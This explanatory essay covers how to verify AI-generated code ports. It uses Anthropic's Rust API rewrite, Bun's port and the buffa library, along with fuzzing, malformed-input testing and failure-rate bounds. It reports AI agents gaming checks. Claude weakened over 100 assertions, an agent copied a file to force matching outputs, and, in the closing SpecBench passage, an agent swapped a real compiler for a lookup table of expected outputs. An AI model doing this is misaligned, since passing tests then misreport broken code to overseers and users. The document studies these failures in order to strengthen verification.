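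Anthropic attributes the delay to what it calls the generator–verifier gap. Checking a finished sudoku takes much less work than solving one, and many projects suit a model because their results are also easier to check than to produce. The company argues that work on a live system can be harder to verify than to generate, because users rely on edge cases and quirks that the test suite doesn't cover.

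menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* relays the company's account that by April the new version passed about 98% of its tests, but only about a quarter of the inputs compared on production traffic matched. The team also found that Claude had weakened more than 100 assertions when porting the tests. In the varint case, a weakened assertion might require only a result greater than zero where the original required 300, so the wrong-order decoder would pass with 5634.

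The weakened assertions can explain part of the gap, but the two figures could differ this much even if no assertion had been weakened. A test usually checks one behaviour, while a real request depends on many and matches only if all of them do. Suppose a request depends on $n$ independent behaviours and each matches 98% of the time. The whole request then matches with probability $0.98^n$, which falls to a quarter at about $n = 69$. This is only an illustration, since real differences aren't independent, and a single error in a field that most requests use would have the same effect. In either case, the share of tests passed is a poor guide to the share of users who would notice no change.

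*Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that the engineers used the old API as their reference. They sent real requests to both versions and compared the results at each stage. A language model's replies vary from run to run, so if each version had called the model separately, the replies would often have differed even when neither version had a bug.

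Anthropic therefore ran the model once and replayed its output through the new version. Say that the old code turns a customer's request $x$ into an input for the model, $a_{\text{old}}(x)$. The model returns a reply $y$, and the old code turns it into the response that the customer receives, $b_{\text{old}}(y)$. The comparison can then check the code on either side of the model separately:

$$a_{\text{new}}(x) = a_{\text{old}}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_{\text{new}}(y) = b_{\text{old}}(y)$$

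Both sides of the second equation use the same recorded $y$, so the model's randomness doesn't affect the comparison. The rest is ordinary code, which should give the same result every time once timestamps and identifiers are accounted for. The first equation needs a separate check because the new code could prepare a different input and still pass the second comparison, which replays the reply to the old input.

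Teams of Claude agents investigated the differences in an isolated environment and proposed fixes, and engineers reviewed every change. Later comparisons on traffic showed whether a fix had worked. One agent made the results match by copying a missing tool description into the new version's files, and the developer rejected this as a workaround. The outputs matched, but they would presumably diverge once somebody edited the original description. Comparing outputs can't distinguish such a workaround from a proper fix, so only human review could catch it. The company says it did not read the text of customers' requests, which must have made some differences harder to explain.

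Anthropic moved public traffic to the Rust version in September without interrupting the service. By its own measurements, the Rust version uses about 70% less processor time per request, and the median wait for the first part of a reply is about 20% shorter. The site menow.fr points out that the processor figure comes from a single region, and that the wait figure covers only Claude Code requests over a shorter period.

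Replay can also miss some faults. In *Same reply, different turn*, Foma (2026) borrowed Anthropic's idea for a small experiment with an invented model reply containing a request for the receiving program to look up the weather in Montréal. Foma cut off the end of the reply and served it with two different headers. When the header gave the original, longer length, the program detected that data was missing, reported an error and never looked up the weather. When the header gave the shortened length, the program treated the reply as complete and continued as normal. A replay tool that recalculates the length from its recording would therefore make an interrupted reply appear complete, and the test would never exercise the code that handles interruptions.

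The same experiment shows that a comparison can miss errors if it stops at the model's reply. Foma's test program asked for forecasts for Montréal and Québec and then attached each forecast to the wrong city. The error was visible only in the next request the program sent.

### Bun

Bun's port from Zig to Rust began with a much better test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. Nobody had to translate them, which removed the risk of weakening the assertions in translation. Willison (2026) describes the suite as language-independent, with a million assertions.

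The suite has a lot to cover because Bun combines a JavaScript runtime with a package manager, a test runner and several other tools, according to its own account from July 2026. Jarred Sumner, who wrote the account, created Bun and now works at Anthropic. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used a pre-release version of the Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

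Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* reports that Bun's 535,000 lines of Zig became 780,000 lines of Rust in 11 days. The team sacrificed good Rust style to keep the new code close to the old, so that a reader could compare them. Before translating everything, Sumner had one agent translate three files by the project's rules and another translate three as an experienced Rust programmer would. A third agent used the differences to improve the rules. This caught two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through 1,448 files.

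Reports conflict on how much of the suite passed. In its coverage of the merge on 14 May, devtake gave 99.8%. In its July guidance on code migrations, Anthropic says that 100% of the existing suite passed on the automated test server before the merge. Most likely, the 99.8% came from an earlier run and the news coverage repeated it. The July figure is better evidence of the code's state at the merge because it is later and Anthropic ran the tests, though Anthropic also sells the model that wrote the code.

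After the merge, people reported nineteen regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old program and no longer did. The million assertions had not caught any of them. The team has fixed all nineteen. The count includes only what people had noticed and reported by July, so the very low rate it implies, about one per 41,000 lines across 780,000 lines, may understate the true rate.

The 100% pass rate is also limited evidence of compatibility because the agents changed the code until no test failed. The first weeks of real use, which revealed the nineteen regressions, were the closest thing Bun had to a held-out test, meaning one that the generator never saw and got no feedback from while writing the code.

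The suite provided weak evidence about memory errors. The project left Zig mainly because of many bugs in manual memory management, which had persisted even though the same suite was used to test the program. The Rust compiler provides better evidence because it rejects many such mistakes, as does a benchmark of 2,000 repeated builds in which memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. However, about 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust permits operations that the compiler cannot check.

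Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and according to Bun's account, "barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code depends on work as they did before, but much weaker evidence about the other parts.

### Testing the judge

Anthropic's July guidance recommends building a "judge", its term for whatever determines that a port is finished, before translating anything. Tests in the original language often call internal functions that the new program won't have. The guidance recommends separating those from tests that use the program's external interface, and rewriting the external tests to run on both versions. Other agents then check the rewritten tests for weakened assertions, which were the problem with the Messages API.

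The team should then run the judge twice, once on the original program, which it must pass, and once on a deliberately broken copy, which it must fail. The second run is mutation testing on a small scale. It can expose a weakened assertion that the first run would miss, such as one that accepts any number greater than zero. Each broken copy checks only one kind of mistake, so the team needs a copy for each behaviour it cares about.

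Many projects have no test suite to inherit. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the Anthropic Labs group, ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the outputs, and agents fixed the new version until all seven matched. Claude then designed a larger set of end-to-end tests and ran it on four consecutive nights, fixing what broke each time. Although the port had already matched on all seven scenarios, these tests caught small annoyances that, in the company's words, "no scenario list would have predicted".

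The guidance concludes that a team without a suite can have Claude build one, because the original codebase is "the ground truth either way". This is reasonable if the aim is to keep the program's behavior unchanged, but it goes too far as a general claim. A suite that takes its expected values from the old program is a large snapshot test and gives no evidence that the old answers were right.

### When the reference changes

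Several teams compare one part of a system at a time. LiteLLM, which gives programs a single interface to many companies' models, is also moving from Python to Rust. It ports one route (a type of request) at a time, starting with the least risky. It tries each route with a single model provider before extending it to the others, and a parity check compares the versions along the way. Danjou's company moved its command-line tool one command at a time, in more than forty separate changes. Small steps make triage easier because a new difference almost certainly comes from the part that has just moved. However, the old and new code have to run side by side for longer, and the old code may change in the meantime.

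Anthropic controlled both versions of its API, and Bun's developers controlled both versions of Bun, so each could move its users to the new version and stop developing the old one. Someone who ports another project's software can't do that. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, pointed out in November 2026 that a port of curl falls behind as the original continues to receive fixes.

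A passing compatibility test can become less reliable as evidence when a new version of the reference program comes out. Suppose a port matches one release of curl on every input tried, and the next release fixes a bug that both programs share. The unchanged port still passes every comparison with the older release, but some of those passes now reflect a known bug. If the bug affects security, attackers can use the published fix to find it in the port. The test record should therefore include the exact version of the reference, and the team has to repeat the comparison with each new release for as long as anyone uses the port.

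## Malformed-input tests

Malformed-input tests check that a program fails safely when a dropped connection, a faulty encoder or an attacker causes it to receive malformed input. Compatibility tests mostly use input that correctly working software would send, so they rarely cover these cases. For a decoder, failing safely usually means reporting an error without using much time or memory.

Success on valid inputs is very weak evidence about invalid ones. Take two varint decoders that differ in one respect: $A$ checks for the end of the data before it reads each byte, and $B$ doesn't. The last byte of a valid varint has a continuation bit of 0, so both decoders stop there and the check in $A$ never makes a difference. If $V$ is the set of valid inputs, then

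$$A(x) = B(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in V$$

Decoders $A$ and $B$ give the same results on every valid varint, so a tester needs malformed input to tell them apart. Given the single byte AC, $A$ reports an error, while $B$ reads past the end of the data and, depending on the programming language, either crashes or returns a number computed partly from whatever bytes come next in memory. Such inputs may be rare in recorded traffic, but an attacker who knows that one works can send it deliberately.

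### Negative cases

A negative case is a hand-written test whose input is wrong in one known way. For the varint decoder, some expected results can come from Google's conformance suite for Protocol Buffers, which has many negative cases of its own. Here are three bad inputs and two unusual but acceptable ones:

| Input | Why it matters | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | The data stops although another byte should follow | Reject | The suite requires it |
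| 80 ten times, then 01 | Eleven bytes, one more than any 64-bit number needs | Reject | Established decoders do; the suite tests only tags |
| 80 nine times, then 02 | The tenth byte has a bit too many | Reject, or drop the bit | The team decides |
| FF nine times, then 01 | The largest 64-bit number | 2⁶⁴ − 1 | The suite requires it |
| B9 E0 80 00 | 12345 with two bytes of padding | 12345 | The suite requires it for 32-bit fields |

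The two acceptable inputs are needed because a decoder that rejected everything would pass every rejection test. The last row covers a case that the official passage on varints leaves open. The suite requires decoders to accept 12345 with two or seven bytes of padding in a 32-bit field, so a team that had decided to reject 80 00 would probably discover the mistake from this test. A program also fails if it reports a runtime error instead of a parse error for bad input.

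Some malformed-input tests need valid data after the malformed part. A Protocol Buffers message can contain smaller messages, each preceded by its length. If the last number in a smaller message is cut short, a faulty decoder may complete it with bytes from the next field. When there is no next field, the same decoder runs out of data and correctly reports an error, so the test passes despite the bug. Google's developers planned to run such cases both with and without valid data at the end, but according to a note in the test suite's source, they have yet to implement the version with it.

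The tester also needs to know whether the program has more than one code path for the same task. prost, a widely used Rust library for Protocol Buffers, has a fast routine for decoding varints (variable-length integers) and a slower one for when the available data might end in the middle of a number. Its developers test both with a number that is too large, because testing only one would not reveal a missing check in the other.

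### Coverage-guided fuzzing

People only write negative cases for problems they have thought of. Fuzzing can find others, and its most common form uses code coverage to decide which of the generated inputs are worth developing further. It keeps a collection of inputs, called a corpus, and repeats a short loop:

1. Choose an input from the corpus, which may start with a single example such as AC 02.
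2. Mutate it by flipping a bit, deleting or repeating some bytes, or inserting part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result and record which branches of the code it takes.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, add the new input to the corpus.
5. If the program crashed or broke another rule, save the input for a person to investigate.

Suppose the fuzzer flips the first bit of the second byte, which turns AC 02 into AC 82. Both bytes now have a continuation bit of 1, but no third byte follows. This is the first input to reach the code that handles truncated data, so the fuzzer keeps it. Later mutations of AC 82 can add bytes until the number is too long.

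A fuzzer can need far fewer attempts if it keeps inputs that are partly correct. Suppose a file format begins with four fixed bytes. A random four-byte guess is right about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, and the fuzzer saves the input that reached it. It then needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, assuming it always changes the right byte. If the program compares all four bytes in one step, partly correct guesses don't reach new code, so testers often supply valid examples to start from.

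Go's *Fuzzing* readme describes separate Protocol Buffers fuzzers for binary data, text and JSON, which OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, runs automatically. This arrangement is typical for a mature library. Apache Thrift, a similar data format, has two kinds of fuzzer for Python, according to its *Python Fuzzing README*. One kind only parses the input, and the other does a round trip. Apache's Ruby instructions add that the Ruby fuzzers can start from a corpus generated by the Rust implementation, because the binary formats are identical. A team testing a port can likewise start from the original program's corpus, reusing inputs that took somebody else a long time to find.

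### What the fuzzer counts as a failure

A fuzzer generates millions of inputs without expected outputs, so it relies on implicit oracles, usually the rules that the program must not crash, hang, misuse memory or exceed a resource limit.

Crashes are easy to detect. Detecting hangs requires a time limit, since no general method can distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is slow. Memory errors can go unnoticed because a program that reads one byte too far often keeps running normally. Testers who work in C or C++ usually compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program at the first invalid one.

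Resource limits take more thought. A decoder needs more memory for a large message than for a small one, so a fixed limit is either too generous for small inputs or too strict for large ones. One option is to let the limit grow with the input:

$$M(x) \le M_0 + k\,|x|$$

Here $M(x)$ is the most memory the program uses on input $x$, $|x|$ is the size of the input, $M_0$ is a fixed memory allowance, and $k$ is the number of bytes of memory allowed per byte of input. If $k$ is 4 and $M_0$ is small, a program that uses 20 megabytes of memory to process a one-megabyte message fails the test, even on a machine with plenty of free memory.

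All of these rules are weak oracles. The wrong-order decoder breaks none of them, and neither would a decoder that rejected every input. Programmers can strengthen the oracle by adding assertions, which stop the program when something they believed impossible happens. Wuffs, a programming language for decoding untrusted files safely, encourages this because its compiler rejects a subtraction unless the programmer proves that the result can't go below zero. Programmers often satisfy this requirement by adding a branch they expect never to run, which reports an internal error. Fuzzers have reached such branches, exposing bugs that produce wrong pixels or stop decoding early. These bugs don't let an attacker take over the machine, but fuzzers would probably have missed them without the extra branches.

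### Rules for rejection

If a complete rule defines which inputs are valid, a script can apply it after each fuzzer run and report any input that the decoder wrongly accepted or rejected. For a 64-bit varint, let $n$ be the position of the first byte whose continuation bit is 0. A strict decoder accepts the input if $n$ exists, $n \le 10$, and, when $n = 10$, the tenth byte is 0 or 1. The rule doesn't check the returned value, so the other layers are still needed to catch the wrong-order decoder.

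The tenth byte can contribute only one bit to a 64-bit number because the first nine carry 9 × 7 = 63 bits. If the tenth byte is 02, its payload is worth 2 × 128⁹ = 2⁶⁴, which is one more than the largest number that fits. The decoder can report an error or drop the surplus bit and return 0.

In *Zero-copy protobuf and ConnectRPC for Rust*, Iain McGinniss of Anthropic writes that the specification doesn't settle whether a decoder should discard surplus bits in a varint's tenth byte or reject the number. He led the development there of connect-rust and of buffa, the Protocol Buffers library underneath it. He says that C++ and prost discard the bits while buffa rejects the number, and he considers both choices defensible. He is right about C++. Google's decoder there rejects a varint whose tenth byte has a continuation bit of 1, but it ignores any surplus bits in a tenth byte that ends the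 number. In the source code of prost 0.13.3, however, the decoder rejects any tenth byte of 2 or more, and the tests require it to. Perhaps McGinniss had another version in mind. Running a reference implementation on an odd input is a faster and more reliable way to learn what it does than reading about it.

The conformance suite has no test for surplus bits in a 64-bit number, and its rules for similar cases differ. If a 32-bit field receives 2³³, the decoder must drop the high bits and return 0. But the decoder must reject an oversized tag, the varint before each field that identifies the field and its type.

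Google added the rule for tags in December 2025, after finding that its own implementations disagreed. Google's *Add conformance tests for overlong varints as tags* (2025) lists four approaches. Java and Go read up to ten bytes, while C++ and upb, a small C library, read up to five. Java and C++ then drop any bits above the 32 that a tag can use, and Go and upb reject the tag. The results for two unusual tags would be as follows, where a tag of 8 means field 1 with a varint in it:

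| Implementation | 88 80 80 80 40, which is 2³⁴ + 8 | 88 80 80 80 80 80 80 80 00, which is 8 with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Java | reads 8 | reads 8 |
| Go | rejects | reads 8 |
| C++ | reads 8 | rejects |
| upb | rejects | rejects |

Differential testing with malformed inputs would quickly find these disagreements, but it couldn't determine which implementation was right, so Google had to choose. It considered silently dropped bits dangerous because two programs could then read the same message differently. It also didn't want to slow down C++ and upb by making them read ten bytes for tags that should never occur. It therefore made upb's behaviour the standard, so the other three implementations now fail at least one of the new tests. Google may delay the fixes until a release in which users expect incompatible changes.

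The argument about dropped bits applies equally to 64-bit numbers, so rejecting numbers with surplus bits is the better default for a new decoder. A decoder that has to agree with Google's C++ on every message would have to drop the surplus bits instead. Either way, the team should write the choice into its negative test cases, because otherwise the generator will make that choice without reporting it.

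### buffa and connect-rust

McGinniss built the buffa and connect-rust libraries in six weeks, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing most of the work under his direction. buffa passed Google's conformance suite for binary data and JSON, and connect-rust passed Connect's own suite. He writes that they passed weeks before he would have called them ready for use, and that a security review then found four faults.

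The first was a missing size limit in the client. The server refused request bodies above a certain size, but the client collected responses of any size. To catch this, a tester would write a fake server that keeps sending data and check that the client stops at its limit with an error. Developers tend to assume that attacks come from the client, so it helps to run every size test in both directions.

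The second fault involved decompression bombs, which are small files that expand enormously; a megabyte of gzip data can become about a gigabyte. connect-rust's own gzip and zstd code stopped at the size limit. But the library also lets users add other compression methods, and the default code for those decompressed everything before checking the size. A test of the built-in methods would never have run that default code. Even a test with an added method could have missed the fault, because the call eventually returns the right error. To catch it, the test has to measure memory use or count the bytes the decompressor produces before it stops.

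The third flaw was a missing time limit. A client that opens an encrypted connection is supposed to send a greeting first, but if it sent nothing, the server would keep the connection open forever. An attacker could open thousands of these connections. The test connects, sends nothing, and checks that the server closes the connection within a set time, such as ten seconds. An ordinary fuzzer is unlikely to find this flaw because it works by sending data.

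The fourth was in the code that reads how long a client is willing to wait. The server accepted a wait of 18446744073709551615 seconds, or about 585 billion years, then panicked (Rust's term for stopping on an unrecoverable error) when it added that duration to the current time. The specification allows at most eight digits, as a comment in the code noted, but the code did not enforce the limit. Boundary tests checking that 99999999 is accepted and 100000000 is rejected would have exposed the fault. Fuzzing might also have found it, but only if the fuzzer ran the later addition too, because the function that reads the number did not itself crash.

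McGinniss writes that "nobody writes a conformance test that sends you a gzip bomb", which is nearly true. Google's suite does contain tests with messages nested 20,000 levels deep, which a decoder should refuse before it runs out of memory. But refusing them is only recommended, and the tests are off by default.

Conformance suites also fail to test some ordinary behaviour. In Protocol Buffers, an enum is a field with a list of named values, such as 0 for mobile, 1 for home and 2 for work. If a newer program adds a value and sends 7, an older program with an open enum keeps the 7 in the field. If the enum is closed, the older program should store the 7 among the message's unknown fields, so that the value is kept if the program passes the message on. McGinniss reports that Go's implementation doesn't support closed enums but still passes the suite, because the suite doesn't test them. In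 a design document, Google confirms that Go doesn't follow the rules here. Google's *Edition Zero Feature* adds that PHP and Ruby treat every enum as open, and Google's *Enum Behavior* says that many implementations don't conform because the rules are subtle.

buffa has a gap in the same area. According to Anthropic's list of known limitations, buffa silently drops an unknown value of a closed enum inside a map, a field that stores pairs of keys and values, although the specification requires it to keep the whole pair. A short test would detect this by decoding a map that contains a 7, encoding it again, and checking that the 7 is still there.

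McGinniss writes that Claude was good at finding gaps between the specification, the tests and the code, but only when he specifically asked it to compare the three and look at how established implementations behaved. Teams using a code generator can make that request a fixed step before release.

### Faults found after release

The security review didn't find everything. In June 2026, Kennedy (2026), in *Endor Labs’ AI SAST Finds Zero Day Memory-Amplification DoS in Anthropic’s buffa*, described a way to exhaust a server's memory with a fairly small message. buffa keeps fields that it doesn't recognise, in case a later program needs them. The cheapest such field takes two bytes in the message, but buffa used about 40 bytes of memory to store it. For $n$ of these fields inside one group, a kind of nested field with start and end markers, the ratio is

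$$\frac{40n}{2n + 2} \approx 20$$

Temporary copies raised memory use to about 22 times the message size. A 64 MiB message used about 1.4 GB and crashed a test server that had 256 MiB available.

buffa did limit how deeply groups could be nested, but not how many fields each could contain. Its documentation advised callers to limit the size of the input, which helps less than it seems to. With a typical 4 MiB limit, one request can still take up 88 MiB, and an attacker can send many at once. Ordinary fuzzing could easily miss this as well. An input of 4 kilobytes would use about 88 kilobytes of memory, and once the loop that reads the fields has run a few times, further fields lead to little or no new code. A test with a memory limit that grows with the input would have caught it, as long as the test included a large message full of unknown fields.

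Version 0.8.0 fixed the fault by limiting each message to a million unknown fields by default, or about 40 MiB of memory. The ratio for smaller messages is unchanged, so a tester would have to set the fixed allowance $M_0$ to at least 40 MiB for the repaired version to pass. OSV's *CVE-2026-55407* (2026) rates the fault's severity 6.3 out of 10. Kennedy reports that Anthropic based this score on a service with several servers that restart automatically, and argues that the fault is more serious for a service with only one server. Kennedy works for Endor Labs, which sells the scanner that first flagged the function. But the scanner flagged a milder problem, with a ratio of about 2, and Kennedy found the worse one by reading further. The mistake also occurs outside generated code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54270* (2026) describes similar memory growth in protobufjs, a JavaScript library, also caused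 by unknown fields that the decoder kept.

Malformed data could not reveal a second buffa flaw. A particular way of using the library triggers it, even when the message is valid. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-55406* explains that a program could keep a reference to part of a decoded message after buffa had freed the memory that contained it. The program might then read whatever another part of the system had stored there. Rust's compiler normally prevents this, but buffa's code declared that the data would last forever. A suitable test is a small program that misuses the reference and that the compiler must reject.

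Version 0.7.0 fixed the second flaw. According to the documentation in Anthropic's *buffa 0.6.0*, the previous version passed the full conformance suite for binary data and JSON, even though it contained both flaws.

### Functional and security pass rates

buffa and connect-rust are only two libraries, and an experienced engineer directed the work on both. *BaxBench* (2025) measured the same problem on a larger scale. The benchmark asks models to write complete backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and it judges each program on both function and security. The researchers tested 11 models and found that even the best rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is poor evidence of how often current models fail.

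The scoring method is still useful, because a functional pass rate alone can't tell a team how much insecure code its functional tests let through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator writes 100 programs, of which 50 pass the functional tests and 20 pass both the functional and the security tests. The functional pass rate is 50% and the combined rate is 20%. For a release gate, the most useful figure is the share of functionally correct programs that are also secure:

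$$P(\text{secure} \mid \text{functional}) = \frac{20}{50} = 40\%$$

A gate with only functional tests would release all 50 programs, including 30 with known security faults. If a better model raised the functional pass rate to 80% but the share of passing programs that were secure stayed at 40%, the gate would release 48 insecure programs. Better functional scores can therefore increase the number of insecure releases unless security also improves.

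Even the 40% is probably too high, since "secure" here means only that a program withstood the attacks in the test. By that standard, buffa would have counted as secure until someone tested it with a message containing a few million unknown fields.

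## How much a pass proves

A clean test run is direct evidence only about the inputs the testers tried. But if they chose those inputs in the right way, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often the program can fail in use.

### The bound for a run with no failures

Suppose a program fails on a share $p$ of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws $n$ of those inputs at random. Each one passes with probability $1 - p$, so the probability that all of them pass is

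$$(1 - p)^n$$

The tester doesn't know $p$, but can work out which values of $p$ would make a clean run unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting $(1 - p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A program that fails more often than this has less than a 5% chance of passing. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1 - p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so the bound is roughly $3/n$.

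In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of $n$ patients had it, and $n$ is above 30, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$.

| Clean tests | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
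| 3,000,000 | about 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Even if the generator's twenty passing tests for the varint decoder had been a random sample with correct expected outputs, the decoder could still fail on about one input in seven.

The 95% confidence describes the test procedure, not the chance that a particular program that passed has a failure rate below the bound. If a generator's programs all fail on 2% of inputs, a 200-case run will stop most of them, but every program that passes will still have a failure rate above the bound.

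### A 200-case screen

For an experiment described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) admitted generated programs only if they passed 200 random cases, then ran the admitted ones on a million more. The worst of them failed 10,469 of the million. Its chance of passing the screen was

$$(1 - 0.010469)^{200} \approx 0.12$$

or about one in eight. Its failure rate of 1.05% is below the 1.49% bound, so the screen worked as well as the calculation says it should. Most of the other faulty programs failed between 100 and 1,000 inputs. A program that fails 419 in a million passes the screen with a probability of about 92%, so 200 cases are nearly useless against faults of that size.

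Whether a bound of 1.5% is good enough depends on the program. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, it would allow 150,000 failures a day, while a bound of one in a million would allow ten. The stricter bound requires about three million tests with no failures. A varint decoder can run that many in seconds or minutes if an established library supplies the expected values, but if each test took a minute, they would take nearly six years.

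### What the bound assumes

The calculation requires test inputs drawn independently from the distribution the code receives in use. A decoder that got every one-byte number wrong could pass millions of tests on random 64-bit numbers and still fail on most real messages. Independence matters too, because two hundred requests recorded from one customer in one minute may provide little more evidence than a single draw.

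A bound also applies only to the setting the inputs came from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the reliability of one operating system varies greatly from site to site. At the time, nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

The oracle has to be right as well. Suppose it detects only a share $d$ of the failures that the test inputs trigger. A clean run then limits the rate of detected failures, $dp$, and the bound on $p$ itself becomes

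$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{dn}$$

An oracle that misses half the failures doubles the bound for 200 cases to 3%. The weakened assertions in the Messages API port also raised the bound, because they lowered $d$ while the number of passing tests stayed the same. If the expected values rest on the same misreading as the code, $d$ is zero for the resulting failures, and extra tests don't help detect them.

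Finally, the code must not change during the test. Suppose case 150 of 200 fails, a developer repairs the program, and the remaining 50 cases pass. Only those 50 are fresh tests of the repaired version, so its bound is 5.8%. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault can be. A reviewer may have good reason to think a one-line repair is harmless, but the release record should identify this as a judgement from reading the code.

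### Very low failure rates

Some software has to be far more reliable than one failure in a million inputs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. A tester would expect to wait that long for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

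The zero-failure bound supports the same conclusion. If the system receives ten inputs a second, the requirement allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure, or 3.4 million years of testing at that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked what a person should believe after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

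$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore support an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of 10⁹ clean hours requires 10⁹ clean hours of testing first. Someone who already had strong grounds for confidence could claim more, but the test would then add very little support to the claim.

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement has diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs take longer to reach and achieve less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused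 an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% over six successive versions. If the fitted trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Programs that run rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement. They warn that slow systems usually need more time per input, and that a person or program also has to check each answer.

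A generator's track record adds less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all of $n$ comparable projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n + 1}{n + 2}$$

Ten good programs out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. Even this assumes that the next task resembles the previous ones.

In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made much longer test runs feasible. As the number of tests stops being the constraint, doubts about the oracle and the test equipment matter more. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. For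 ordinary generated code, this point is probably more useful than a fixed limit. Three million decoder tests take little computing time, so a reviewer should spend the time on checking where the inputs and expected values came from.

### Choosing among candidates

Code generation makes it easy to produce a hundred versions of a program and keep one that passes. Suppose each of 100 candidates fails on 1.05% of inputs. About 12 of them will pass a 200-case screen by luck. If the team releases one of the 12, it will have a clean test record but the same failure rate as the 88 rejected candidates.

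At 1.05%, the released program is still within the bound. If all 100 candidates instead fail on 2% of inputs, each has only a 1.8% chance of passing. But if their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 83%, so a procedure that should release a program this bad less than 5% of the time would usually release one.

A team that records how many candidates it tried can correct for this. For the chance that any candidate above the bound passes to stay under 5%, each one may have at most a 0.05% chance, so with $N$ candidates

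$$p_{\max} = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{N}\right)^{1/n}$$

For 100 candidates and 200 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.7%. To get back to the original 1.49%, the team would need 508 tests, which is a modest amount of extra testing. The correction fails if the team doesn't know how many candidates were tried, and a coding agent may discard dozens of attempts without reporting them.

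The formula $(1 - p)^n$ also fails if the generator has access to the tests and can revise the code until they pass, because the chance of passing is then close to 100% for good and bad programs alike. In the extreme case, a decoder could store the right answers to all 200 test inputs and return zero for everything else. It would pass every time, so 200 clean results would put no limit on its failure rate.

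### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results on visible tests can differ from results on hidden ones. The researchers gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which it could use over many rounds of revision. The researchers then ran an average of 93 hidden tests on the finished code.

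The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible suite might test joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test has one query that does both. The researchers designed the held-out tests to add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program for each task passes both suites. They define the gap as the difference between the shares of tests passed:

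$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden tests. With Claude Code, the average gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three methods of searching for a better version. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, but size alone is a poor predictor of the gap for any particular program (R² = 0.21). The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

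Four programs show what the gap can consist of:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made from a lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first two rows show a selection effect. Early in the run, the agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The search method selected the version with the best visible score, so it picked the table.

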